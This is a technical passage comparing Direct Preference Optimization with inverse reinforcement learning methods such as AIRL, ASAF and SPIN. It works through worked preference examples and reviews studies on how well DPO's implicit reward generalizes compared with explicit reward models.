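The paper refers to maximum-entropy RL through control as inference, the framework that treats choosing good actions as inference in a probability model, and cites Levine's 2018 tutorial for it. The reference comes in an analysis of why PPO can be unstable. There, RLHF training appears as minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_r)$, which is the same as maximizing

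$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ acts as a soft value function. Leaving it out doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can make the gradient estimates very noisy, and a network that learns the value can be hard to train. DPO's implicit reward already includes this normalization.

Rafailov and colleagues' DPO paper does not cite the earlier work on structured discriminators. The December 2023 version has 49 references, and the July 2024 version adds two papers by Jaques and colleagues on RL with a KL penalty. Neither version cites AIRL, GAIL, IQ-Learn, ASAF, Finn and colleagues' 2016 paper on GANs and IRL, or any work by Ziebart or Uchibe, although Uchibe and Doya's KL-penalized expert leads to the same log-ratio in a one-step problem. The related-work section discusses RLHF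 and learning from preferences, but not IRL from demonstrations.

Several people contributed to both lines of work. Chelsea Finn is the first author of the 2016 paper and a co-author of DPO. Stefano Ermon co-wrote DPO, GAIL and IQ-Learn. Sergey Levine co-wrote AIRL and the paper on advantage-weighted regression, and he wrote the tutorial. These overlaps aren't evidence that one classifier led directly to the other, and a missing citation can't show what DPO's authors had in mind.

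The paper's author contribution statement is more direct evidence. In discussions with Eric Mitchell, Rafailov proposed using autoregressive reward models, which build up a score token by token as a language model does. He also derived the DPO objective. Archit Sharma started the discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO and wrote the first analysis connecting it with DPO. Finn, Ermon and Christopher Manning supervised the research and suggested ideas and experiments. The statement mentions neither GANs nor IRL. It fits the citations well, since weighted regression uses the same exponential formula and the derivation needs nothing from adversarial training.

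A year later, two of DPO's authors, Rafailov and Finn, did connect it with IRL in *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes the closed-form policy as well known and credits it to Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper and Levine's tutorial. (It prints the inverted formula with $-Z(x)$ instead of $+\beta\log Z(x)$, which is harmless because the term cancels.) It names maximum-entropy RL and IRL as foundations of its analysis, which treats each token as an action, and credits Garg and colleagues' IQ-Learn with first using the mapping between Q-functions and rewards in IRL.

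## AIRL's and DPO's classifiers compared

To set the two classifiers side by side, treat a whole answer $y$ as a single action and the prompt $x$ as the state. AIRL's logit scores one answer, and DPO's scores a pair:

$$\text{AIRL:}\quad f(x,y) - \log\pi(y|x)$$
$$\text{DPO:}\quad \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}$$

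| | AIRL | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifier learns | $f$ | $\pi_\theta$ |
| What stays fixed as it learns | the current policy $\pi$ | the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
| Negative examples | new samples from $\pi$ | answers that people rejected, collected in advance |
| Meaning of the label | the expert produced this | a person preferred this answer to the other |
| Normalizing constant | $f$ absorbs it | it cancels between the answers |
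| RL step | after every classifier update | none |
| Logit after ideal training | zero | the difference in reward |

Both logits contain an answer's log-probability under the policy being trained, but with opposite signs. If AIRL's policy doubles the probability of an answer while $f$ stays the same, the logit and the reward for that answer both fall by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The same doubling in DPO raises the answer's implicit reward by $0.69\beta$. DPO's trained policy takes the place of $f$, and its reference policy takes the place of AIRL's policy, which is the distribution that the classifier compares with the expert.

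This is why DPO, like ASAF, needs no RL step, and its classifier is closer to ASAF's than to AIRL's. At $\beta = 1$, DPO's score for a single answer is ASAF's logit with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the generator.

### One demonstration and one reference sample

ASAF labels answers one at a time and DPO compares two, but a classifier of demonstrations can also work on pairs. Suppose that one answer comes from a demonstrator with distribution $p$, the other comes from a distribution $q$, and a coin toss decides their order. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y_1$ is the demonstration is

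$$\frac{p(y_1)\,q(y_2)}{p(y_1)\,q(y_2) + q(y_1)\,p(y_2)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y_1)}{q(y_1)} - \log\frac{p(y_2)}{q(y_2)}\right).$$

Substituting $\pi_\theta$ for $p$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for $q$ gives DPO's formula at $\beta = 1$. If each pair consists of a demonstration and a sample from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, minimizing DPO's loss makes $\pi_\theta$ equal to the demonstrator's distribution.

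Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) train a model this way in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. Their method, SPIN, needs only prompts with good answers. In each round, the current model $p_t$ generates an answer to every prompt, and a copy of $p_t$ learns to prefer the dataset's answer. The loss is DPO's, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and $p_t$ as the reference. The copy becomes the current model for the next round.

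The SPIN and DPO models started from the same base model, a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on the UltraChat200k dialogues. SPIN reused 50,000 prompts from those dialogues, while the DPO model trained on about 62,000 answer pairs that GPT-4 had judged. The table gives scores on GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), and the average over these and three other benchmarks.

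| | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| One more epoch of ordinary fine-tuning | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 | 57.23 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | 63.16 |
| DPO from the base model | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | 61.31 |
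| SPIN, then DPO | 37.98 | 60.07 | 59.68 | 64.05 |

SPIN overtook DPO in its second round without using any preference labels. Over three quarters of its total gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and its MMLU score fell slightly. Its training answers came from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues that OpenAI's models generated, although Chen and colleagues describe the answers as human. SPIN's demonstrator was therefore another language model, probably a stronger one.

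SPIN's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is odd in theory, because both methods have the same target. The model being trained and its reference copy are equal at the start of each round, so, as with ASAF and behavioural cloning, the two methods can stop only at the same points, given the same data. SPIN's advantage must therefore come from the path training takes, perhaps because training against the model's own answers discourages particular mistakes that another pass over the good answers would not correct.

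Chen and colleagues prove that the best model after a round is

$$p_{t+1}(y|x) \propto p_t(y|x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

and take this as confirmation that the process converges to the data. That depends on $\lambda$. Taking logarithms shows that each round multiplies the error in the log-odds between any two answers by $1 - 1/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a single round removes the error, and at $\lambda = 5$ each round removes a fifth of it. Below $\lambda = 1/2$ the error grows. The experiments used 0.1 for three rounds and 5 for the last, and at 0.1 a perfectly trained model would overshoot ninefold in every round. Two epochs per round at a low learning rate presumably kept the model far from that optimum. From the second round on, half of the negative examples also came from the previous round's model, although the logit subtracts only the latest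 model's log-probability. AIRL has the same mismatch when it keeps old samples.

"Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models" calls SPIN and DPO "fundamentally different" because SPIN is iterative, needs no preference data and allows other convex losses. It also notes that SPIN's objective resembles that of the relativistic GAN, whose discriminator compares a real sample with a generated one. SPIN's data and schedule differ from DPO's, but within a round, with the logistic loss used in the paper, its classifier is the same as DPO's.

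### What preference labels change

In the standard dataset that Rafailov and colleagues describe, both answers come from the reference policy, so neither is a demonstration. A small example shows that DPO does not learn how much more common an answer is among chosen answers than among rejected ones, although treating the chosen answers as demonstrations would suggest that it does.

Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives answers A, B and C the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, $\log 2$ and $\log 4$. People choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so B beats A with probability $\frac23$ and C beats A with probability $\frac45$. Both answers in a pair are independent draws from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and if they are identical, a coin toss decides the winner. A therefore wins a fraction $0.5\cdot\frac12 + 0.3\cdot\frac13 + 0.2\cdot\frac15 = 0.39$ of its comparisons. An answer's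 share of the winners is twice its reference probability times its win rate, since each pair contains two answers and one winner.

| Answer | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Reward | Share of winners | Share of losers | Log of winners/losers | DPO's policy, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.61 | −0.447 | 0.263 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.693 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.201 | 0.316 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.386 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.847 | 0.421 |

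DPO's implicit rewards for B and C exceed that of A by 0.693 and 1.386, as the true rewards do. An unrestricted classifier that sees one answer at a time and predicts whether that answer won learns the log-ratio in the sixth column, which is higher than A's by 0.648 for B and 1.295 for C.

The pointwise gaps are smaller because this classifier averages over opponents. If $w$ is an answer's average win rate and $\operatorname{Var}$ is the variance of its win probability across opponents, the slope of its log-odds with respect to its reward is $1 - \operatorname{Var}/(w(1-w))$. This is below 1 whenever the opponents differ in reward. The result assumes that every answer meets the same mix of opponents. Dropping pairs of identical answers breaks that assumption, since A then never meets A, and the gaps become 1.232 and 2.043, which are too large. Long answers are rarely identical, so the case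 where the gaps shrink is more relevant.

Applying the pairwise formula to the example's winners and losers violates its assumption that the two answers are independent draws from two distributions, because whether an answer wins depends on its opponent. Pairing each winner with a random loser for the same prompt would restore independence, and training DPO on these shuffled pairs would give gaps of 0.648 and 1.295. Shuffling keeps the same winners and losers but removes the information in their original pairing, which DPO uses.

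There is still a sense in which preferences act like demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrator followed the policy in the last column and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ supplied the other answer. For a pair consisting of A and C, the probability that C is the demonstration is

$$\frac{0.421\cdot 0.5}{0.421\cdot 0.5 + 0.263\cdot 0.2} = 0.8,$$

which is also the probability that a person prefers C. This holds for every pair and every reward, because the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r)$. So once the two answers are known, a Bradley–Terry choice between two reference answers has the same distribution as a label that marks a demonstration from the *optimal* policy. Only the frequency of each pair differs. Preferences thus let DPO imitate a demonstrator who doesn't exist, while the winners themselves come from a much less selective distribution.

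### DPO as ratio estimation

Several papers describe DPO as a way of estimating a ratio, but they don't all mean the same ratio. The one that fits the example is in Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*. They show that DPO's optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}\left(\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2|x)}{P(y_2\succ y_1|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

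For C and A the right side is $0.4\cdot 4 = 1.6$, and DPO's policy does make C 1.6 times as likely as A. DPO estimates the last ratio from the data. This is the ratio between the probabilities of the two possible outcomes of a single comparison, and it is a density ratio over ordered pairs of answers. Kim and colleagues fit it with other losses from the Bregman family, which use a convex function to measure the error of an estimated ratio. DPO is the member of this family that uses logistic regression. With a flexible enough model, all these losses have the same optimum, so any difference in performance comes from limited models and imperfect training. Kim and colleagues' preferred loss gave a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters a length-corrected win rate of 55.9% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. *BSO* (2026), which presents safety alignment as density-ratio matching, also writes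 DPO's logit as a double ratio of the two policies and the two answers.

*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ranking form of noise-contrastive estimation, in which a classifier has to pick one real observation out of a set that also contains $M$ noise samples. The loss is DPO's when $M = 1$, the preferred answer is the real observation and the rejected answer is the noise sample. The rejected answer then helps to estimate a partition function, as the sampler's trajectories do in guided cost learning. This interpretation assumes that preferred answers come from the optimal policy. They don't in the example, but the calculation for A and C shows that the label probabilities are the same as if they did, so the loss still has the right optimum.

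The same paper concludes that if the rejected answer is used to estimate a partition function, it should be one that the current model rates highly. The method therefore selects rejected answers from several candidates, with probabilities that depend on the current implicit reward, and an online version generates new candidates. This makes DPO more like AIRL, where the policy supplies such hard negatives without any selection because its samples come to resemble the expert's as it improves.

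The pointwise alternative is practical as well, because users of a chatbot often rate single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use DPO's implicit reward as the logit for one answer, and prove that the resulting loss is always larger than DPO's on the same pairs. With $a$ for the winner's implicit reward and $b$ for the negative of the loser's, this follows from

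$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-a} + e^{-b} + e^{-(a+b)} > 1 + e^{-(a+b)}.$$

The pointwise loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, but the two have different optima, so minimizing the first does not necessarily minimize the second. In experiments, the plain pointwise loss did worse than DPO. Subtracting a constant $\delta$ from every implicit reward, set halfway between the average for liked answers and the average for disliked ones, made it match DPO, or outperform it in some settings. The proposed explanation is that the shift tightens the bound.

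Normalization suggests another reason why the constant helps. To make $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equal the log-ratio of winners to losers in the example, the policy would need probabilities of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.47, which sum to 1.15. No policy has these probabilities, but one could match the log-ratio up to a constant. DPO doesn't need the constant because it cancels within each pair. (The density ratio that Jung and colleagues estimate explicitly is between the prompts of liked and disliked answers, to correct for users asking about different things in each.)

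Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, estimate the ratio between the distributions of preferred and unpreferred answers, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and handle the normalization correctly. If people label answers from the reference policy and a fraction $t$ of the labels is positive, then $\pi_{\text{ref}} = t\,p^+ + (1-t)\,p^-$. They use this relation to express $p^-/p^+$ in terms of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the trained policy, which converges to $p^+$ with enough data. They assume that $t$ is the same for every prompt, which holds if each prompt has one winner and one loser but may not hold for ratings of single answers.

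Their main argument against DPO is that real preferences may not follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which case more data won't bring DPO to the right answer. For instance, no set of rewards can explain people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but a distribution of winners always exists. Their method is consistent, but it converges to this distribution, $p^+$, which is a less ambitious target than DPO's. In the example, $p^+$ is (0.39, 0.33, 0.28), with an average reward of 0.62, compared with 0.49 for the reference policy and 0.80 for DPO's. With one winner per pair, $p^+$ can never make an answer more than twice as likely as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. DPO has no such limit, and at $\beta = 0.1$ its ideal policy would choose C 99.9% of the time.

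### RLHF as imitation of the chosen answers

The strongest claim of this kind comes from Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, who cite GAIL, AIRL and IQ-Learn and argue that RLHF implicitly imitates the chosen answers. They model those answers with the energy-based policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r)/Z$ and look for the reward that makes them most likely. The loss contains $\log Z$, which they approximate using only the two answers in each pair. The result is

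$$-r(x,y_w) + \log\big(e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}\big) = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

the usual loss for a reward model. The RL stage of RLHF then turns the energy-based policy into one that can generate text directly.

However, the approximation changes the result. In the example, the exact loss would make the policy equal to the distribution of winners, with reward gaps of 0.344 and 0.585, while the approximate loss gives gaps of 0.693 and 1.386. Once two answers have been sorted into a winner and a loser, they are not a fair sample from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the approximate loss differs from the exact loss by more than sampling noise. RLHF and DPO can be described as imitating a hypothetical optimal demonstrator, but not as imitating the answers people chose.

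Xiao and colleagues also derive DPO using contrastive predictive coding, a method closely related to ranking noise-contrastive estimation. They assume that chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ and rejected ones from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Each pair then consists of one demonstration and one reference sample, so the derivation is sound if the assumption holds, but only for $\beta = 1$. Their substitution removes $\beta$ from the loss, although the printed result still contains it. In the example, the rejected answers follow the distribution (0.61, 0.27, 0.12), while the reference distribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so the assumption is false even apart from the dependence within pairs.

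Their own method, direct imitation learning (DIL), fits the ratio of the policy to the reference with other Bregman losses, and scores each answer separately. It beat DPO on all six reported benchmarks with each of two base models. The largest difference was on GSM8K, where a Llama-3 model scored 46.3 before preference training, 38.7 after DPO and 49.0 after DIL. They attribute this partly to DPO lowering the probability of the chosen answers during training, while lowering that of the rejected ones further. DIL lowered the probability of the chosen answers less. An imitator of the chosen answers should make them more likely, so this result fits the description of DIL as imitation learning better than it fits the claim that DPO is a special case of imitation learning.

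### Contrastive Preference Learning

People may compare segments of a robot's behaviour that start in different states, and DPO's cancellation then fails. With deterministic dynamics, the discounted reward of a segment of $k$ steps equals the sum of its discounted soft advantages plus $V^*(s_0) - \gamma^k V^*(s_k)$. These value terms don't cancel between segments with different start and end states, as they do between two complete answers to one prompt, which share a start and have no reward after they end.

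Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the problem by changing the model of human judgement. They assume that people compare regret, or how far each segment falls short of optimal behaviour. If neither of two segments reaches the goal, but one moves towards it and the other away, their total rewards are equal, yet a person would probably prefer the first. In this model the logit is the difference in discounted soft advantages. Since the soft advantage is $\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$ at temperature $\alpha$, the classifier becomes

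$$P(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t) - \alpha\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\right),$$

where $\sigma^+$ and $\sigma^-$ are the preferred and the rejected segment and the outer $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The policy's log-probability stands for the advantage, just as AIRL's unrestricted $f$ does at convergence, and it has the same positive sign. With a KL penalty instead of an entropy bonus, the advantage becomes $\alpha\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, a form that *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which both segments consist of one action from the same state. They also identify their loss as a form of noise-contrastive estimation and cite Gutmann and Hyvärinen. Two authors of DPO, Rafailov and Finn, are among the authors, so within months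 of DPO's publication they had connected this kind of loss with contrastive estimation.

The paper proves that the learned advantage is always the optimal advantage for some reward. This is a weak guarantee, since any policy is soft-optimal when its own log-probabilities are the reward. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) raises the more serious objection that regret depends on the policy that produced the segment, while the optimal advantage assumes optimal behaviour after each action. Treating the two as equal can make mediocre behaviour look optimal.

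On six simulated manipulation tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, Contrastive Preference Learning usually did better than a method that first learns a reward and then runs offline RL. When the observations were images, it also trained 1.6 times as fast with less than a quarter of the parameters. But the labels were synthetic and followed the regret model, which favours Contrastive Preference Learning. Results were mixed with 100 or 500 real human labels on two simulated robots, one walking and one hopping. Contrastive Preference Learning scored 109.1 against the reward-learning method's 88.6 on one hopping dataset, but 48.3 against 71.6 on one walking dataset.

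### Is DPO a reinvention?

The case for treating DPO's classifier as a relative of AIRL's rests on the log-ratio. By 2014, Uchibe and Doya had derived a reward equal to the log-ratio of two behaviours' probabilities, and in 2020 ASAF trained a policy by training a classifier built from such a ratio. SPIN shows that DPO's loss also works for imitation, with demonstrations as the preferred responses and the model's own samples as the rejected ones. The Bradley–Terry model gives each pair the same label probabilities as it would have if one sample were a demonstration from the optimal policy. Someone who knew ASAF could have reached DPO by replacing the demonstrations with people's choices between two samples.

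But that question leads to a different kind of learning. ASAF and SPIN are trained to match the demonstrator, so their target can't be better than the demonstrations. In the example, DPO raises C from 20% to 42%, although C makes up only 28% of the winners, because comparisons show how much better C is. For a demonstration classifier, $\beta = 1$ is the only value at which a single optimization returns the demonstrator's distribution, whereas with preferences $\beta$ is a choice about how strongly to optimize the reward.

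Another important difference is that DPO keeps its reference policy fixed, and its logit converges to the difference in reward between the two answers. AIRL, ASAF and SPIN instead update the distribution they compare with the expert until the classifier can no longer distinguish the two. Pairing matters less, because classifiers trained on demonstrations can use it too, but it means DPO does not need a normalizing constant, and it preserves the record of which answer was preferred.

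DPO rediscovered a classifier built from two policies, and there was good reason for the DPO paper to cite the earlier work, but DPO is not a reinvention of AIRL. DPO can improve on the answers in its data because of preference labels, not the log-ratio, and AIRL has no counterpart to those labels. AIRL's claim about transfer depends on splitting $f$ into a state-only reward and a shaping term, which DPO does not do.

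## Whether DPO's implicit reward is disentangled

A disentangled reward, in the sense of Fu and colleagues, still leads to the right policy when the dynamics change. Whether DPO's implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ has this property depends on what counts as an action. If a whole answer is one action, there are no dynamics to vary, so in theory the reward carries over. If each token is an action, the reward contains the same kind of shaping as unrestricted AIRL's, and AIRL's remedy doesn't remove it. However, the failures that researchers have measured seem to come instead from how language models generalize from a limited set of comparisons.

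### Whole answers

If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data cover every answer, DPO's implicit reward differs from the true reward only by a number for each prompt. The episode ends after one action, so a developer can change only the reference policy and the strength of the KL penalty. With a new reference policy $\pi'$ and a new strength $\beta'$, the optimal policy is proportional to

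$$\pi'(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta'\big),$$

and normalization removes the number that depends on the prompt. The result is the policy that the true reward would give, so an ideal implicit reward learned with one language model could train another.

This works only because the reward divides by the original reference policy's probabilities. Using $\log\pi_\theta$ alone as the reward would pass the reference policy's tendencies on to the new model.

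### Tokens

In *From r to Q*, where each token is an action, Rafailov and colleagues assume that there is no discounting and that the value after the end of an answer is zero. If $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for a per-token reward $r$ with the KL penalty, then

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

Summed over a finished answer, the values cancel except for that of the prompt. The sum is the answer's total reward minus $V^*(x)$, which also cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt. The loss is therefore DPO's usual loss, and every DPO model already defines a reward for each token. (The paper calls this log-ratio the optimal advantage. By its own definition of $Q^*$, which includes $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the advantage is $\beta\log\pi^*$, so the two differ by the reference term.)

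Comparisons of finished answers determine each answer's total reward up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, but they don't determine how to divide that total among the tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a shaping term, and prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains a log-ratio.

How the log-ratio divides the reward among tokens depends on the reference policy. Suppose that answers have two tokens, that $\beta = 1$, and that the answer "a c" gets a reward of $\log 3$ at the end while all others get zero. If the reference policy chooses every token with probability 1/2, the soft value is $\log 1.5$ at the prompt and $\log 2$ after "a", so the implicit reward is 0.29 for "a" and 0.41 for "c". If the reference policy instead follows "a" with "c" 90% of the time, the implicit rewards become 0.39 and 0.07. The true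 reward hasn't changed, but "a" gets more of the credit because the reference policy is now more likely to follow it with "c".

Such rewards can still be useful. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and inserted two errors, a salary of 250k instead of 38k and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The token rewards of a DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that this demonstration is qualitative.

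They also tried beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most likely. Under the optimal policy, searching for likely text is the same as searching for a high total of reward and $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Five beams raised the win rate on 256 prompts by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

### Why a state-only reward doesn't help

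AIRL separates reward from shaping by fitting $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, where $g$ depends only on the state. In text, this restriction barely limits the reward, because the next state contains the action. The following argument is derived from Fu and colleagues' conditions, but neither their paper nor *From r to Q* states it as a theorem.

Every text has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token. Take any score $c(s,a)$ for tokens, set $h$ to zero at the prompt, and define it for longer texts by adding up the scores:

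$$h(s') = h(s) + c(s,a).$$

Then $h(s') - h(s)$ equals each token's score, with $g = 0$. (With discounting, the right side is divided by $\gamma$.) Any other $g$ also works if $g(s)$ is subtracted from the right side. A perfect fit to the expert's log-probabilities, or to DPO's log-ratios, therefore gives no information about $g$.

Fu and colleagues' theorem rules out this freedom by requiring all states to be linked through common predecessors. This condition, called decomposability, fails here because only alternative continuations of the same text are linked. "The cat sat" and "The cat slept" share the predecessor "The cat", but no chain of such pairs connects either of them to "The cat sat down".

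This argument treats every finished answer as a separate state. If all answers instead lead to a single end state, $h$ can have only one value there, and every text with at least one generated token is linked to every other through that state. Restricting the reward to states then does select a reward. If $R(y)$ is the score of a finished answer, $g(y)$ is $R(y)$ minus the score the answer would have received had it ended one token earlier. But this formal identification would depend on data that hardly exist, because nobody asks people to judge answers that break off in the middle of a word, and demonstrations rarely stop there either.

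For ordinary text generation, the ambiguity is mostly harmless because appending a token always has the same effect. It matters more when something other than the model supplies part of the next state, as users do in multi-turn conversations and websites do for browsing agents. Rafailov and colleagues suggest applying DPO in both settings.

Suppose an agent can call either of two search tools, one of which returns a better page, and the tools later swap results. As in the earlier example with two end states, a new agent trained on the old log-ratios still favours the old call, while an agent rewarded for the page itself switches. So once the environment can change, DPO's token reward is entangled in AIRL's sense.

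### New prompts and answers from other models

The available experiments do not test whether DPO's implicit reward is disentangled. They test transfer, which for a language model can mean applying a reward to new prompts, to answers from other models, or to the training of a new policy. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalizes compared with an explicit reward, and called for a more comprehensive study than their test on news articles.

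Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same three language models. The explicit model adds a layer that outputs a score, while the implicit one uses DPO's log-ratio. They trained each on one of three preference datasets, then measured how often it ranked the preferred answer higher on held-out data from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged here over the three training sets.

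| | Same dataset: implicit | Same dataset: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

DPO's implicit reward and the explicit reward model perform about equally on data like their training data. On other datasets, the explicit model scored higher in all nine combinations of model and training set, by 2.8 points on average. Both lost at least ten points on average when the dataset changed, so changing the data mattered more than the choice of reward. Some of that loss may come from noisier labels in the other datasets.

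These datasets differ in both prompts and answers, so Lin and colleagues also varied each separately with Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit reward model did better in both cases.

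Some individual results were exceptions. After training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, Gemma-2B's implicit reward was about one percentage point more accurate than the explicit one on two of the five other datasets. It also scored higher on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, at 60.1% against 56.3%.

### Sensitivity to wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* A language model turns a text into a vector, its hidden representation, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An explicit reward model scores the finished answer by multiplying this vector by one learned vector. The implicit reward depends on token probabilities, which the model computes using a separate learned vector for each token.

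Suppose that people prefer the one-word answer "great" to "poor", and that training changes only these final vectors. The explicit model's vector moves towards the representation of "great" and away from that of "poor". If "excellent" has a representation similar to that of "great", its reward rises too. DPO changes the vectors for "great" and "poor" but not those for "excellent" and "terrible", because the effect on the normalizer cancels within the pair. The implicit rewards of the two unseen words stay equal, however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove that under these conditions the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate on answers with unseen tokens.

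With longer answers, the implicit reward can rank pairs worse than chance. The token probabilities at each position sum to one, so making "great" more likely can make "excellent" less likely. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on four answers that expressed agreement and four that expressed disagreement. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models ranked every pair correctly, and the implicit ones only about 2%. This is close to a worst case because the training set had so few distinct answers, but it confirms the predicted effect.

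More realistic tests used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on general chat data or on mathematics, and divided the test sets by whether they changed mainly the wording or the subject. For chat, the wording changes were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish.

| Training data | Test | Implicit accuracy (%) | Explicit accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
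| Chat | Same dataset | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| Chat | Changed wording | 60.2 | 66.5 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 51.5 | 98.8 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51.7 | 50.5 |

The explicit models did better whenever the wording changed, although using a different mathematics dataset may change more than the wording. In the third row, the implicit reward did clearly better, which is consistent with the theory but not explained by it. This also conflicts with Lin and colleagues' results. Their Gemma-2B models, trained on the same chat data, scored 71.7% with the implicit reward and 83.0% with the explicit one on RewardBench's reasoning questions. The two studies used different models and training settings, so it is too early to say which reward works better on a new subject.

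Razin and colleagues also tested a popular alternative explanation, that the implicit reward is worse because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be much harder than checking one. Accuracy was 99.3% with the implicit reward, slightly higher than with the explicit one, but the model trained with the implicit reward never generated a correct route. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before. If training raises that probability from one in a trillion to three in a trillion, the implicit reward rises by $\beta\log 3$, but the model will almost never produce the answer.

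These failures come from finite data and from how the network computes its score, so they are not entanglement in AIRL's sense. That entanglement comes from reward shaping, which would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect fit, but which cancels when one ranks two complete answers to the same prompt.

### Training a new policy

Lin and colleagues' last experiment is closest to AIRL's transfer test. They learned both rewards from UltraFeedback, then sampled eight answers to each prompt in a new set. They used each reward to pick the best and worst answers to each prompt, and trained the policy on these pairs with another round of DPO. The table shows the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

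| Reward | Base model | After DPO | New round 1 | New round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |
| Explicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the explicit reward's better generalization. That may be right, but the test also puts the implicit reward at a disadvantage. The policy started from the DPO model that defined this reward, and in theory that model is already optimal for it. The explicit reward model could add information that the policy didn't have. Training a different base model on each reward would be a fairer comparison.

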